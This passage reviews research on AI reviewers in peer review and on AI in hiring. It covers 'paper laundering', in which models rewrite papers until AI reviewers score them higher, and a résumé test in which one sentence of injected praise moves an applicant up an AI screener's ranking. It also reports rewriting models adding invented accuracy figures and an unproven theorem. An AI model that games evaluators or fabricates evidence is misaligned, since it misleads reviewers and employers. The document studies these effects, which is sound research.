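Area chairs also use AI. Up to 49% of ICLR 2025 metareviews were AI-assisted, according to the same word-frequency method. Among papers with similar average ratings and similar disagreement among reviewers, an AI-assisted metareview was associated with a higher chance of acceptance. The coefficient was 0.214, or about 24% higher odds, equivalent to a 55% chance instead of 50%. An average rating 0.06 points higher was associated with the same increase. The published margin of error, about ±0.01, is narrower than a sample of roughly 19,000 papers can support.

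Area chairs may use a model more often for acceptances, where they mainly need to summarise praise, and write rejections themselves, so the metareview result doesn't show that AI makes them lenient. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 papers and asked for decisions, it accepted only 44, all of them among the 107 that the area chairs had accepted. GPT-4o was therefore too strict when it read reviews, although it had been too generous when it read papers. The area chairs were evidently not just copying a model's verdicts.

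### A simulation that found a preference for AI papers

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, reached a different conclusion by simulating a conference. They took 100 human-written ICLR papers on ten topics and had DeepSeek models write 100 more from the same keywords. Another DeepSeek system then reviewed all 200, playing three reviewers, the authors who replied to them and an area chair. It accepted papers with an average score of at least 6.

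The AI-written papers averaged 6.21 and the human-written ones 5.94. In comparisons of papers with the same keywords, the AI-written paper scored higher 66% of the time and the human-written one 26%. Because so many scores were close to 6, a difference of 0.28 points had a large effect on decisions. The system accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones.

Self-preference can't be the only reason, because GPT-4o and a Gemini model also gave the AI-written papers higher scores when they reviewed papers on three of the topics. Gemini's gap, 0.35 points, was the largest.

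Thirteen people with graduate training in computer science then judged the 15 pairs in which the AI-written paper had the biggest lead. In 30 judgements made without knowing who had written the papers, they chose the human-written paper 17 times, the AI-written one 10 times and neither 3 times. The researchers had disguised the human-written papers by removing figures and appendices, which if anything put those papers at a disadvantage. But three of the judges were co-authors of the study, and six had never reviewed a paper. The AI reviewer was also most likely to have overrated the AI-written paper in these 15 pairs, so they don't show how often it was wrong across all 100 pairs.

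The AI-written papers also had the advantage of invented results. Running real experiments would have taken too long, so Li and colleagues had the models predict the results. These predictions could be tidier and more impressive than the real results that human authors had to report. A reviewer who believed the numbers could reasonably have scored the AI-written papers higher.

The two studies probably disagree in part because the papers they examined were different. At real conferences, the papers that Sharma and colleagues classified as AI-assisted were often weak, presumably in ways reviewers could see. In the simulation, models wrote the papers entirely and could make up whatever evidence a paper needed. The simulation also had no human reviewers to correct a model's verdict.

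Leniency towards weak papers can't explain the simulation's result by itself. If the AI-written papers were worse and the reviewer couldn't tell, the two groups should have received about the same score, but the AI-written papers scored higher. The invented results or the style must have helped them. Style probably contributed, since human-written papers also scored higher after a model polished part of their text, and *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports that wording can change an AI review even when the research stays the same.

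### Conferences for AI-written research

Two conferences have since used AI reviewers on real AI-generated research. At ICAIS 2025, a conference on AI scientists, three AI reviewers scored 82 AI-generated papers and 32 human-written ones, and a human expert made each final decision. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *AiraXiv* that the conference accepted 31.7% of the AI-generated papers and 50% of the human-written ones. The AI reviewers gave the AI-generated papers lower average scores among both accepted and rejected papers.

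Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI reviewers did not systematically favour AI writing. It rules out a preference strong enough to outweigh the papers' flaws, but if the papers deserved even lower scores, the AI reviewers may still have overrated them.

Agents4Science, held in October 2025, required an AI system to be the main author of every paper. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes how three models reviewed the 253 complete submissions on a scale from 1 to 6. Human experts then reviewed the 79 papers that averaged at least 4, and the organisers accepted 48.

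The models differed in strictness by far more than any estimate of favouritism so far. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23, although the organisers had adjusted the models' instructions to match human scores on old ICLR papers. On the 79 papers that experts also reviewed, GPT-5's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.91 points, and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini called one paper groundbreaking and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had picked only the favourable results.

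Agents4Science had no human-written papers for comparison, so it can't show whether its reviewers preferred AI writing, but it does allow a comparison between degrees of AI involvement. Authors reported that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of the submissions, but in only 14.9% of the accepted papers. Both the models and the human experts influenced the decisions, so it isn't clear which were harder on fully AI-driven work.

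### How newer models score papers

Several studies from 2026 compare models newer than GPT-4o with human reviewers, and many of these models still score papers too highly. When Baumann and colleagues had models review 60 ICLR 2026 papers, GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude 6.1, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. In the 50 papers that Fichtl and colleagues studied, human reviewers also averaged 4.3, while GPT-5 averaged 6.8 and two open models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3, each averaged 7.9. GPT-5's scores correlated with the human averages at 0.62, so it ranked the papers in a broadly similar order.

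If a conference accepts a fixed share of papers, a reviewer that adds three points to every score does little harm, because the ranking stays the same. A reviewer that compresses scores into a narrow range does more harm. If nearly every paper gets a 6 or a 7, small differences decide which ones are accepted, and a slight preference for one style of writing can matter as much as the research.

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested three models on 300 ICLR 2026 papers. A third had been rejected, a third accepted as posters and a third chosen for talks, the highest category. The table gives the median ratings.

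| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models could tell accepted papers from rejected ones, a clear improvement on GPT-4o. None could tell posters from talks, and none used the lowest or highest rating. Only Gemini was more generous than people to the rejected papers. But the sample left out withdrawn papers. Arbuzov and colleagues found that more than half of the lowest-scoring tenth of papers at ICLR 2025 were withdrawn, so this test probably included few of the very weak papers to which AI reviewers had been most lenient.

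Human scores also predict the final decision better than AI scores. Baumann and colleagues compared the two on 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had both human reviews and reviews that Pangram's detector classified as fully AI-generated. If one accepted and one rejected paper are drawn at random, the average human score ranks them correctly about 82% of the time and the average AI score about 71%. The comparison somewhat favours the human reviewers, because most reviews were human, so the human averages usually combine more opinions, and because area chairs may have given less weight to reviews that looked AI-generated.

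Compression could get worse if developers train AI reviewers on past reviews, many of which now contain AI text. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) tested this by adding synthetic reviews to a reviewer model's training data. Among papers with an official rating of 3, the share that the model rated 5 or 6 rose from 54.7% to 68.5%.

How generously AI reviewers score papers still depends heavily on the model. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had six AI reviewers rate the same 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave an average score of 8.08 and rated 96% of the papers as a weak accept or better, while Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an average of 3.95 and rated only 7% that highly. Which model reviews a paper can therefore matter much more than whether a model helped to write it.

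That experiment mainly tested how AI reviewers respond when they know that authors used AI. ICLR now requires every paper to include a statement about AI use, so Leysen and colleagues changed only this statement in each paper. Admitting to AI help with writing, code or research did not significantly change any reviewer's ratings, compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI. All six reviewers gave lower ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work. The reduction ranged from 0.22 points for Haiku, when it wrote a full review first, to 4.12 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, when it gave only a rating.

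Three of the six also gave significantly lower ratings when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments while the authors checked each step. Gemini 4 Argon's ratings fell by 0.48 points when it gave only a rating. In a simulated conference that accepted the top 27.4% of papers on Argon's ratings alone, accepted papers lost their place 16 percentage points more often when they disclosed this use of an agent than when Argon rated them again unchanged.

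## Rewriting a submission to suit the evaluator

An author who expects a model to review a paper can ask a model to review the draft first. Authors can't rehearse this way for human reviewers, who differ from paper to paper and are usually anonymous. A model's review costs a few cents, so the author can keep revising until the score goes up, even without knowing why it did. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) connects this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Even if an evaluator's scores track quality now, they may stop doing so when authors write for the evaluator.

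### Substance plus style

A simple model treats the score as a sum:

score = substance + style

A submission's substance is the applicant's qualifications, the student's argument or the researcher's results, and its style is how it presents them. Substance can take years to improve, but a language model can change the style in minutes. If the evaluator gives style any weight, changing it is the easiest way to gain points.

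*Can AI Judge You?*, a 2026 audit, gives a rough idea of how much substance affects scores in hiring. A model called MiniMax-M3 gave a résumé for a software engineering job an average of 72.0 out of 100. When the researchers removed three required qualifications, the average fell to 59.5, a drop of about four points for each. In the invented example below, three applicants start with equally plain résumés, and polishing a résumé adds six points to its score.

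| Applicant | Required qualifications missing | Nobody polishes | Only B polishes | Everyone polishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 72 | 72 | 78 |
| B | One | 68 | 74 | 74 |
| C | Three | 60 | 60 | 66 |

When only B polishes, B overtakes A despite lacking a qualification the job requires. The original order returns if everyone polishes, but scores are higher, so an employer with a fixed pass mark of 75 would interview A, whom it would otherwise have rejected. Real gains are probably less even, since people who already write well have less to gain.

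### Rewriting 60 papers

In a position paper for ICML 2026, Baumann and colleagues tested how far rewriting could raise the scores of research papers. They define "paper laundering" as cosmetic rewriting that raises an AI reviewer's score without improving the science. Conferences forbid fabricated research and hidden instructions to evaluators, but an author can have a model reword a paper without breaking any rule.

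The researchers drew 60 papers at random from those under review at ICLR 2026 and had AI reviewers rate them from 1 to 10. A model then used the AI reviewer's criticisms to rewrite each paper for a higher score. The researchers tested 24 combinations of four instructions, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (the same two and Claude Sonnet 4.5).

Scores rose by 0.45 points on average, and the gain was statistically significant in nearly every combination. Each rewrite cost about $0.25, and nobody checked the rewritten text. The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which is consistent with self-preference. But both rewriters were GPT models, so Claude may just be less responsive to rewriting in general.

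A gain of 0.45 points is large for scores given by AI reviewers. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate 64 papers from earlier ICLR conferences. The accepted papers averaged only 0.94 points more than the rejected ones, so the gain from laundering was about half that gap. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different papers and instructions.

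The rewrites contained more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and more emphatic ones, such as "strong" and "robust". Baumann and colleagues report increases of 78% and 45%, but they calculated these by comparing the number of words added with the number removed. The average rewrite added 52 hedging words and removed 29, and added 34 emphatic words and removed 23. The average paper therefore gained about 23 hedging words and ten emphatic ones, which is a much smaller change in a full-length paper than the percentages suggest.

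The extra hedging probably didn't cause the higher scores. *Style over Substance?* used a model to rewrite 504 ICLR 2026 papers in a confident style and a cautious one while keeping the content the same. Each of the six AI reviewers gave the confident version the higher score more often than the cautious one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21% of the papers only in the confident version and 3% only in the cautious one.

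Most of that difference seems to come from reviewers penalizing caution. The cautious versions had about nine times as many hedging words as the originals, and all six reviewers scored them lower. Only two reviewers scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals. An author who already writes with ordinary confidence may therefore gain little by sounding more certain.

Baumann and colleagues read five laundered papers that had gained at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but some added interpretations that the experiments did not support. One paper had a new section of test results with invented accuracy figures, and another had a new theorem without a proof. Some of the 0.45 points may therefore have come from false evidence rather than style, but these five papers don't show how common such additions were, because the researchers chose papers with large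 gains.

### Keeping the evidence fixed

Hatzel and colleagues similarly object that the laundering instructions did not restrict the model to cosmetic edits and may have encouraged larger ones. They ran their own test on 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for the main conferences on language processing. The same open model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed and edited the papers for ten rounds. They also had it review unedited papers repeatedly to see how often scores changed by chance.

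| What the editing model could do | Papers whose score rose | Papers whose score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | 28% |
| Follow a laundering instruction without the requests for new content | 31% | 25% |
| Make only cosmetic edits | 36% | 22% |
| Make any change, including inventing evidence | 36% | 28% |

Cosmetic edits had a real but small effect. The effect of the adapted laundering instruction was not significant by the researchers' strict threshold, although its p-value of 0.012 would pass the more common 0.05. Permission to invent evidence helped less than cosmetic editing. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the invented evidence may have contradicted other parts of the paper, or that the model's safety training mostly kept it from inventing results.

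Yang and colleagues got much larger gains by revising each paper repeatedly. Their system ran up to eight rounds of revision, kept the versions that reviewers scored highest, and left the experiments, figures, equations and numbers unchanged. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points across three AI reviewers, and three-quarters of the papers gained at least one point. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average gain was 1.24 points, more than the 0.94-point gap between accepted and rejected papers in the earlier comparison. When they tried a single rewrite in the style of Baumann and colleagues, scores rose by only about 0.3 points.

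Changing how a paper explained its importance worked better than polishing its sentences. But scores for papers with obvious experimental gaps, such as results from only one dataset, stopped rising at about 5 to 5.5, so the reviewers still gave some weight to missing evidence.

An author can raise a paper's score without knowing which model the conference uses. In a smaller test, papers that Yang and colleagues had revised to suit one model gained 1.42 points when the same model reviewed them and 0.88 points when a different one did. Polishing a paper without aiming at a particular reviewer can also help. In the simulated conference run by Li and colleagues, it raised the average score of human-written papers from 5.69 to 5.94.

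### Is it gaming or improvement?

Reviewers are supposed to value clear writing, so a clearer paper may deserve its higher score. People often like AI editing too. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, had 20 experts in language processing compare passages from papers with versions revised by GPT-3.5. Across 200 pairs, the experts rated the revised versions clearer and more exciting overall, although they preferred many of the originals. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of readers chose an AI-edited abstract as their favourite, while about 27% to 28% each chose the human-written and the fully AI-generated ones.

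Baumann and colleagues agree that models can make papers more readable, but argue that laundering involves no human oversight, adds no experiments and is meant only to suit the reviewer's preferences, while a paper's authors remain responsible for anything the model makes up. This is a good argument against submitting an unchecked rewrite. It doesn't show that the higher scores were undeserved, because a rewrite meant to raise a score can still make a paper easier to understand.

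The separate ratings within a review are better evidence. If a rewrite only makes a paper clearer, the presentation rating should rise and the scientific contribution rating should stay about the same. Yang and colleagues describe one paper whose overall score rose from 3 to 6, while its ratings for soundness, presentation and contribution all rose by the same amount. The AI reviewer first criticized the paper for using only two datasets. The rewrite described the same two datasets as "complementary", and the next review repeated the word as praise.

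That is a single paper, but *Style over Substance?* found something similar in a larger sample. Confident wording made the AI reviews more positive about methods, theory and contribution as well as presentation. Some of this effect may be legitimate, because clear prose can help a reviewer notice a contribution. But that doesn't explain the datasets well, since the reviewer already knew about both.

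Yang and colleagues also asked three people to judge whether the science was the same in 30 pairs of original and rewritten papers. The judges were not told which version was which. Only 20 pairs met the researchers' standard for preserved content. On a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 means unchanged, the experimental setup averaged 1.93 and the main claims averaged 0.97. The researchers still conclude that the scientific content had not changed. That conclusion seems too generous, because a paper's claims are part of what reviewers judge. If the rewritten papers claimed more on the same evidence, they became less accurate.

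None of these rewriting experiments had human reviewers score both versions blind. GPT-5.1 listed this as a weakness in its review of the manuscript by Baumann and colleagues, which is printed in their appendix. Hatzel and colleagues call for such a comparison. Each reviewer would see one version, without knowing whether a model had rewritten it, and rate its clarity, soundness and contribution separately. The case for real improvement would be much stronger if human scores rose as much as AI scores, but if only the AI scores rose, the rewriting would mostly be gaming the AI evaluator.

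The study would need to be fairly large because human reviewers disagree so much. If ratings of the same paper have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and each version gets one review, the difference between the two ratings has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1. For 60 papers, the margin of error on the average gain would be 1.96 × 2.1 / √60, or about 0.5 points, which is too wide to detect a gain of 0.45 reliably. Narrowing it to 0.2 would take more than 400 papers.

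Even then, people might make the same mistake as the models. *Style over Substance?* cites a 2020 experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, who found preliminary evidence that readers rate the same research lower when its abstract sounds less like native English. So reviewers would also need to check whether the rewritten claims still matched the evidence.

### Rewritten papers become more alike

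Baumann and colleagues also measured how much the 60 papers resembled each other. To compare the abstracts and introductions, they used the same kind of software that Abdulhai and colleagues used on student essays. Average similarity rose 6.5% after laundering, from 0.497 to 0.529. Baumann and colleagues warn that if laundering spreads, scientific writing will converge on whatever style AI reviewers reward, just as AI reviews already resemble each other more than human reviews do.

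The experiment shows that the papers became more alike, but not that the reviewers' preferences caused this. Closely related models did all the rewriting, which could also explain the result, since a single human editor who revised 60 papers by different people would probably make them more alike too.

Polishing has a similar effect when no reviewer is involved. In *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025), researchers had several versions of ChatGPT polish 1,000 abstracts written by Chinese scientists in 2020. The polished abstracts had more sophisticated vocabulary and more compact sentences, the same changes the researchers found in published papers from 2024. Miletić and Falk found that AI-improved text had less varied vocabulary, and that language-processing papers published after ChatGPT's release used "utilize" more and "use" less.

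AI reviewers could still add to the pressure, which might affect what researchers study as well as how they write. Li and colleagues found that three AI reviewers gave lower scores to papers about the limitations of models than to comparable papers that proposed new methods.

### Rewriting essays and résumés

There is less direct evidence on rewriting essays to suit an AI grader. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* reports that essays a model wrote to satisfy each part of a rubric earned grades at least as high as students' essays did. Its authors caution that the students had worked under time pressure with little chance to revise.

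A rubric limits how much style can add to a score. In the Korean study by Park and Han, all 72 ratings of AI essays gave full marks for spelling, so more polishing could not have raised that part of the score. *Content vs. Form* (2026) measures the effect of style directly by using a model to rewrite the same student essay at several levels of language skill and discarding any version that changes the content. Graders could use the same method to measure how many marks a rewrite adds.

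A better-written essay may not lead to a better outcome. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that AI improved essay quality on a measure based partly on admissions officers' ratings, yet applicants with AI-written essays were penalized.

In hiring, the closest equivalent to laundering is the polishing test by Xu and colleagues, in which most of the larger models clearly preferred the polished summaries. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a change that takes even less effort, adding one sentence of general praise, with no new qualification, to the résumé of one of ten equally qualified applicants. DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that résumé up 4.2 places on average, close to the maximum possible average gain of 4.5 places from an average starting place of 5.5. GPT-4o-mini moved it up only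 0.6 places.

Differences in experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. When half the applicants had ten years of experience and half had five, the sentence helped a less experienced applicant in 41% of DeepSeek's rankings, sometimes enough to overtake someone with twice the experience. GPT-4o-mini's rankings hardly changed. Among equally qualified applicants, the advantage shrank as more résumés included the sentence, and it almost disappeared with DeepSeek once about 80% of them did.

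## What happens to applications as signals of ability

A sentence of praise that appears in nearly every résumé cannot help an employer choose between applicants. Well-written cover letters used to help because good ones took effort, but they could become just as uninformative. Economists have been measuring what employers lose when good letters no longer take effort, mostly with data from one large online job market.

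### Why effort carries information

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence argued that a degree could reveal ability even if the student learned nothing useful, as long as less able people found the degree harder to get. Economists call this costly signalling, and it also applies to cover letters.

Suppose a letter tailored to a particular job improves an applicant's chances enough to be worth half an hour of work. An able applicant understands the job and can write the letter in 15 minutes, while a less able one needs an hour. Only the able applicant writes one, so the employer can treat a tailored letter as a sign of ability even if the job involves no writing. If a model can write the letter in one minute for either applicant, both will send one.

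Real signals are less reliable, because some able people send generic letters and some less able people work hard on theirs. The next example has 100 able and 100 less able applicants.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Able applicants who send a tailored letter | 80 | 95 |
| Less able applicants who send one | 20 | 85 |
| Chance that the sender of a tailored letter is able | 80 / 100 = 80% | 95 / 180 = 53% |
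| Chance that the sender of a generic letter is able | 20 / 100 = 20% | 5 / 20 = 25% |

An employer who picks someone at random has a 50% chance of getting an able worker. A tailored letter used to raise that chance to 80%, but now raises it only to 53%. A generic letter is still a bad sign, but only 20 of the 200 applicants send one, so the employer can rule out few people.

The signal weakens because AI narrows the gap between the two groups. If AI had raised the able group to 95 and left the less able group at 20, an applicant with a tailored letter would have an 83% chance of being able (95 / 115), slightly higher than before.

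### An AI letter writer on Freelancer.com

On Freelancer.com, employers post short remote jobs, such as repairing a website, and workers bid for them with a price and a short proposal that serves as a cover letter. In April 2023 the site added a tool that writes the proposal in one click. Only workers on membership plans costing $8.95 a month or more could use it, and employers could not see who had it.

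*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) studied 5.8 million bids for about 114,000 jobs over eight months around the tool's launch. The study measured tailoring on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post. Workers who got access to the tool had averaged about 0.11 before the launch. In one of the paper's examples, an employer wanted a horizontal scrolling section on a website, and an AI-written letter that repeated most of the request scored 0.54.

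The researchers estimated the tool's effect by taking the change in letters by workers who had access and subtracting the change in letters by workers who didn't, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. Access raised tailoring by a modest 0.16 standard deviations on average, because workers with access used the tool for only about 19% of their bids. For letters written with the tool, the estimated increase was 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had previously written the least tailored letters gained the most, so the gap between workers narrowed, as in the example above.

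Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, by 0.38 percentage points from a base of 7.4% (a relative increase of 5.2%), but this result did not hold in the researchers' robustness checks. The two groups were also very different before the launch, when workers with access sent about 19 bids per active week and the others sent about two.

The study's best-known result comes from a simpler comparison of all bids before and after the launch. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. Before the launch, letters that were one standard deviation more tailored had a callback rate about half a percentage point higher. Afterwards, the difference was about a quarter of a point. Tailoring therefore decided few callbacks even before the launch. Its link with job offers disappeared after the launch.

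The tool may not have caused the whole fall, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier and employers were hearing a lot about AI writing. But employers seem to have become more sceptical of letters in general. The link weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the rest, though workers may have written some of those with other models. Employers who had hired on the site before also discounted tailoring more (by 51%) than new employers did (by 29%).

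Employers relied more on workers' records instead. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which the site calculates from past jobs and reviews, grew by 22%. The link between reputation and final offers did not change significantly, so the shift happened mainly when employers decided whom to contact.

Cui and colleagues detected no change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project, or in the wages workers asked for and received. This is reassuring about the market as a whole, at least in the first months, but employers may have filled the same share of jobs with different workers.

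Some of the old signal may survive in how people edit. Workers submitted more than three-quarters of the AI-written letters within a minute of clicking the button. When a worker spent about three minutes longer than usual editing, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference given the average of 0.44%. The extra editing may not have caused the extra offers, since workers may edit more when a job suits them. But if employers can see the effect of that editing in the letter, they can still learn something from it.

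### Letters stopped predicting good work

Employers would have been wrong to discount letters if good workers still wrote better ones. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested whether they did, using 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on the same site between January 2021 and July 2024. They had Llama 4 Maverick grade the letters on nine criteria, such as whether the worker had understood the task, and combined the grades into a score from 0 to 18.

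Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of getting the job as much as lowering the bid by $26, when the average bid was about $149. Workers who spent longer on a proposal got higher scores and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The proposals were informative even though most took under two minutes, including the time spent reading the job post.

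By the spring of 2024, the same improvement was worth only as much as a $15 price cut. Among proposals written with the site's AI tool, the ones that took longer had lower scores. A hired worker's score no longer predicted whether the job would end with a five-star rating, although the time spent on the proposal still did. Employers were therefore right to give the text less attention.

### A simulated market without letters

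These observations don't show whether employers ended up with less able workers, so Galdin and Silbert built a structural model, a set of equations describing how workers and employers make decisions. In the model, each worker has an ability and a cost of doing the job, and chooses a price and how much effort to put into the proposal. More able workers find this effort easier. The employer sees the price, the proposal and the worker's record, estimates ability from them and hires whoever looks like the best value.

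The researchers fitted the model to the data from before ChatGPT. They then simulated a market without proposals, where employers could judge workers only by price and visible characteristics such as reputation and country, and workers could choose new prices. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

Part of the reason is that abler workers tended to have higher costs, perhaps because they had better-paid alternatives, so they could not cut their prices as far. Reputation and the other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. If that estimate is right, the employers in the study by Cui and colleagues were turning to a signal that is hard to fake but a poor substitute for the information they had been getting from the letters.

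The effect on the whole market was much smaller. Average wages fell by 5% and workers' total gains from the market by 4%, partly offset by the time they saved on writing. Employers gained very slightly, because lower wages made up for less able workers. The total benefit to both sides fell by 1%.

The 19% and 14% changes come from a simulation, and nobody has observed them in a real market. The simulation assumes that letters carry no information, whereas employers in 2024 still valued them at more than half the earlier dollar amount. It also assumes that employers have no new way to assess applicants, such as a test. Galdin and Silbert inferred ability from each worker's price and effort, so the results depend on the model being right about why people put effort into proposals.

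The observed wages can't show whether the simulation is right. In the researchers' data, the average winning bid fell from $113 to $108 after ChatGPT's release, close to the simulated 5% drop, but bids as a whole fell by about 4%, and many other things changed between 2021 and 2024.

### Experiments on spotting expertise

In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) measured accuracy directly, because they knew which applicants were experts. In 2023 they had 343 people write job applications or start-up pitches, both in a field where they had experience and in one where they had none. Each person wrote first without ChatGPT and then with it. About 800 people with hiring or investing experience read the results and estimated the probability that each writer was an expert.

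The researchers report that ChatGPT increased screening errors by 4% to 9%. The 4% figure measures how uncertain the readers were, and the 9% figure comes from the logarithm of the squared error, which gives extra weight to changes among small errors. The squared error itself rose by only about 1%, which was not statistically distinguishable from no change. With ChatGPT, readers made fewer very accurate guesses and also fewer badly wrong ones. It seems to have increased their uncertainty more than their errors.

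They also said they would pay 6% to 9% more for a background check or market research, about $2 extra per application. The researchers had told them which texts involved ChatGPT, which employers usually don't know.

Applicants from countries where English is not a main language showed the opposite pattern. ChatGPT improved the experts' texts more than the non-experts', and readers judged these applicants more accurately. Perhaps the experts knew enough of their field's English vocabulary to guide the model. As in the case from the first example where AI mostly helps able people, banning AI help could sometimes make screening worse.

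Better letters don't necessarily bring more interviews. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues randomly gave some of 137 Dutch university students access to ChatGPT while they wrote to one of four large companies, such as Philips and PwC. Company recruiters, who didn't know there were two groups, rated the ChatGPT group's letters more than 0.2 standard deviations higher, with the biggest gains among weaker applicants. But the recruiters were no more likely to want to interview the ChatGPT group. ChatGPT improved the introductions and conclusions, while the recruiters cared most about clarity and the applicant's motivation. With only 137 students, the experiment could have missed a small effect on interviews.

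### The cycle between applicants and employers

Many people in the recruiting business describe what comes next as an arms race. Applications take less effort to write, so people send more of them. Employers can't read them all, so they use software to screen them. Applicants then write for the software, the text becomes even less informative, and employers turn to referrals, tests or interviews. Daniel Chait, chief executive of Greenhouse, calls this a "doom loop". Colliander (2026), in *AI-kapprustning på arbetsmarknaden*, quotes him as saying that for the first time neither side of the market is satisfied. Greenhouse sells recruiting software, so it benefits if employers believe their current methods are failing. The job site Indeed, whose chief executive speaks of a "vicious cycle" in Fore's *Indeed CEO says the job market is stuck in a ‘vicious cycle’* (2026), has a similar interest.

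On Freelancer.com, a worker can now produce a tailored cover letter with one click, and researchers have found that most of those who use the tool hardly edit the result.

Applications also grew in number, but the cause is less clear. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average job received 28.9 applications before ChatGPT and 62.7 afterwards. The number of people applying rose by 46% and the number of applications per person by 23%, even though the second period was three months shorter. Most of the growth therefore came from new applicants. They may have applied because letters had become easier to write, or because other work was scarce. Cui and colleagues saw no large increase after the AI tool arrived, probably because the site limits how many bids a worker can send each month.

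Figures for ordinary jobs come mostly from companies that sell hiring services. *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026), by Past the Bots, which sells résumé tools, cites a report by Workday, a maker of personnel software, in which the median filled job attracted 69 applicants, up from 58 a year earlier. The 30% increase in Burleigh's *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (2026) is relative to the years before the pandemic, so it reflects much more than the effect of AI.

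When applications increase, each applicant has a reason to send even more. Galdin and Silbert estimated from clicks that employers considered about 12 applications per job before ChatGPT and 17 afterwards. This was a smaller share of the total, and an application's chance of winning the job fell by 55%. To win the same number of jobs as before, an applicant would have had to apply more than twice as often.

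The next two steps have much weaker support. Surveys show that some employers screen with AI, but not that they adopted it because applications had become easier to produce. Rewriting experiments show that applicants can raise an AI evaluator's score, but they don't measure how many applicants try. Freelancer.com doesn't provide the missing evidence, because people chose whom to contact and hire there, with the help of a ranking based mainly on reputation.

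Those people noticed that letters had become less informative and adjusted. An AI evaluator with fixed instructions might keep giving them high scores. Galdin and Silbert's grading model, Llama, is an accidental example. It gave proposals written with the site's AI tool an average of 11.9 out of 18, against 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. In the earlier period, the highest-scoring proposals won jobs nearly four times as often as average, but by 2024 employers hired applicants with high-scoring and low-scoring proposals at about the same rate. An employer screening with Llama's scores would still have put the AI-written proposals near the top.

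This comparison only suggests how an AI screener might behave, since the study used Llama to measure proposals, not to make hiring decisions. An employer could also tell a real screener to ignore the letter, but someone would first have to notice that the letter has lost its value. That is harder for a company that never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed. Any self-preference in the screener would add to the problem.

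Evidence for the last step, the move to other signals, is mixed. Employers' behaviour on Freelancer.com shifted measurably towards reputation scores. The readers in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment only stated what they would pay. In a follow-up survey, those readers who hired people named interviews more often than any other option as their preferred alternative. None of these studies measured referrals.

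Interviews used to be too expensive for a large pool of applicants, but AI can now conduct them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel in which a company received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned most of the eligible applicants to an AI or a human interviewer. Human recruiters made the decisions in both groups. Applicants interviewed by AI received more job offers, and more of them started work and stayed through the first months. The experiment shows that AI interviews can work, but it doesn't show that employers are adopting them because cover letters no longer signal ability.

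An AI interview costs the employer little but still takes up the applicant's time, so completing one may itself be a signal. *Better Together* (2025) reports that people who completed an AI interview, even those who failed it, were much more likely to report a new job later than people who didn't complete one. Completing the interview apparently showed how badly someone wanted a job, which is useful to an employer but different from ability. The signal would weaken if applicants could have a model do the interview for them.

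### Who loses

People without a track record have the most to lose when employers rely on one. A new worker on Freelancer.com has no reviews and can't earn any without a first job. A careful proposal was one of the few ways a newcomer could compete with someone who had 50 good reviews. Cui and colleagues warn that relying more on reputation may favour established workers, though they did not measure how many newcomers lost work as a result.

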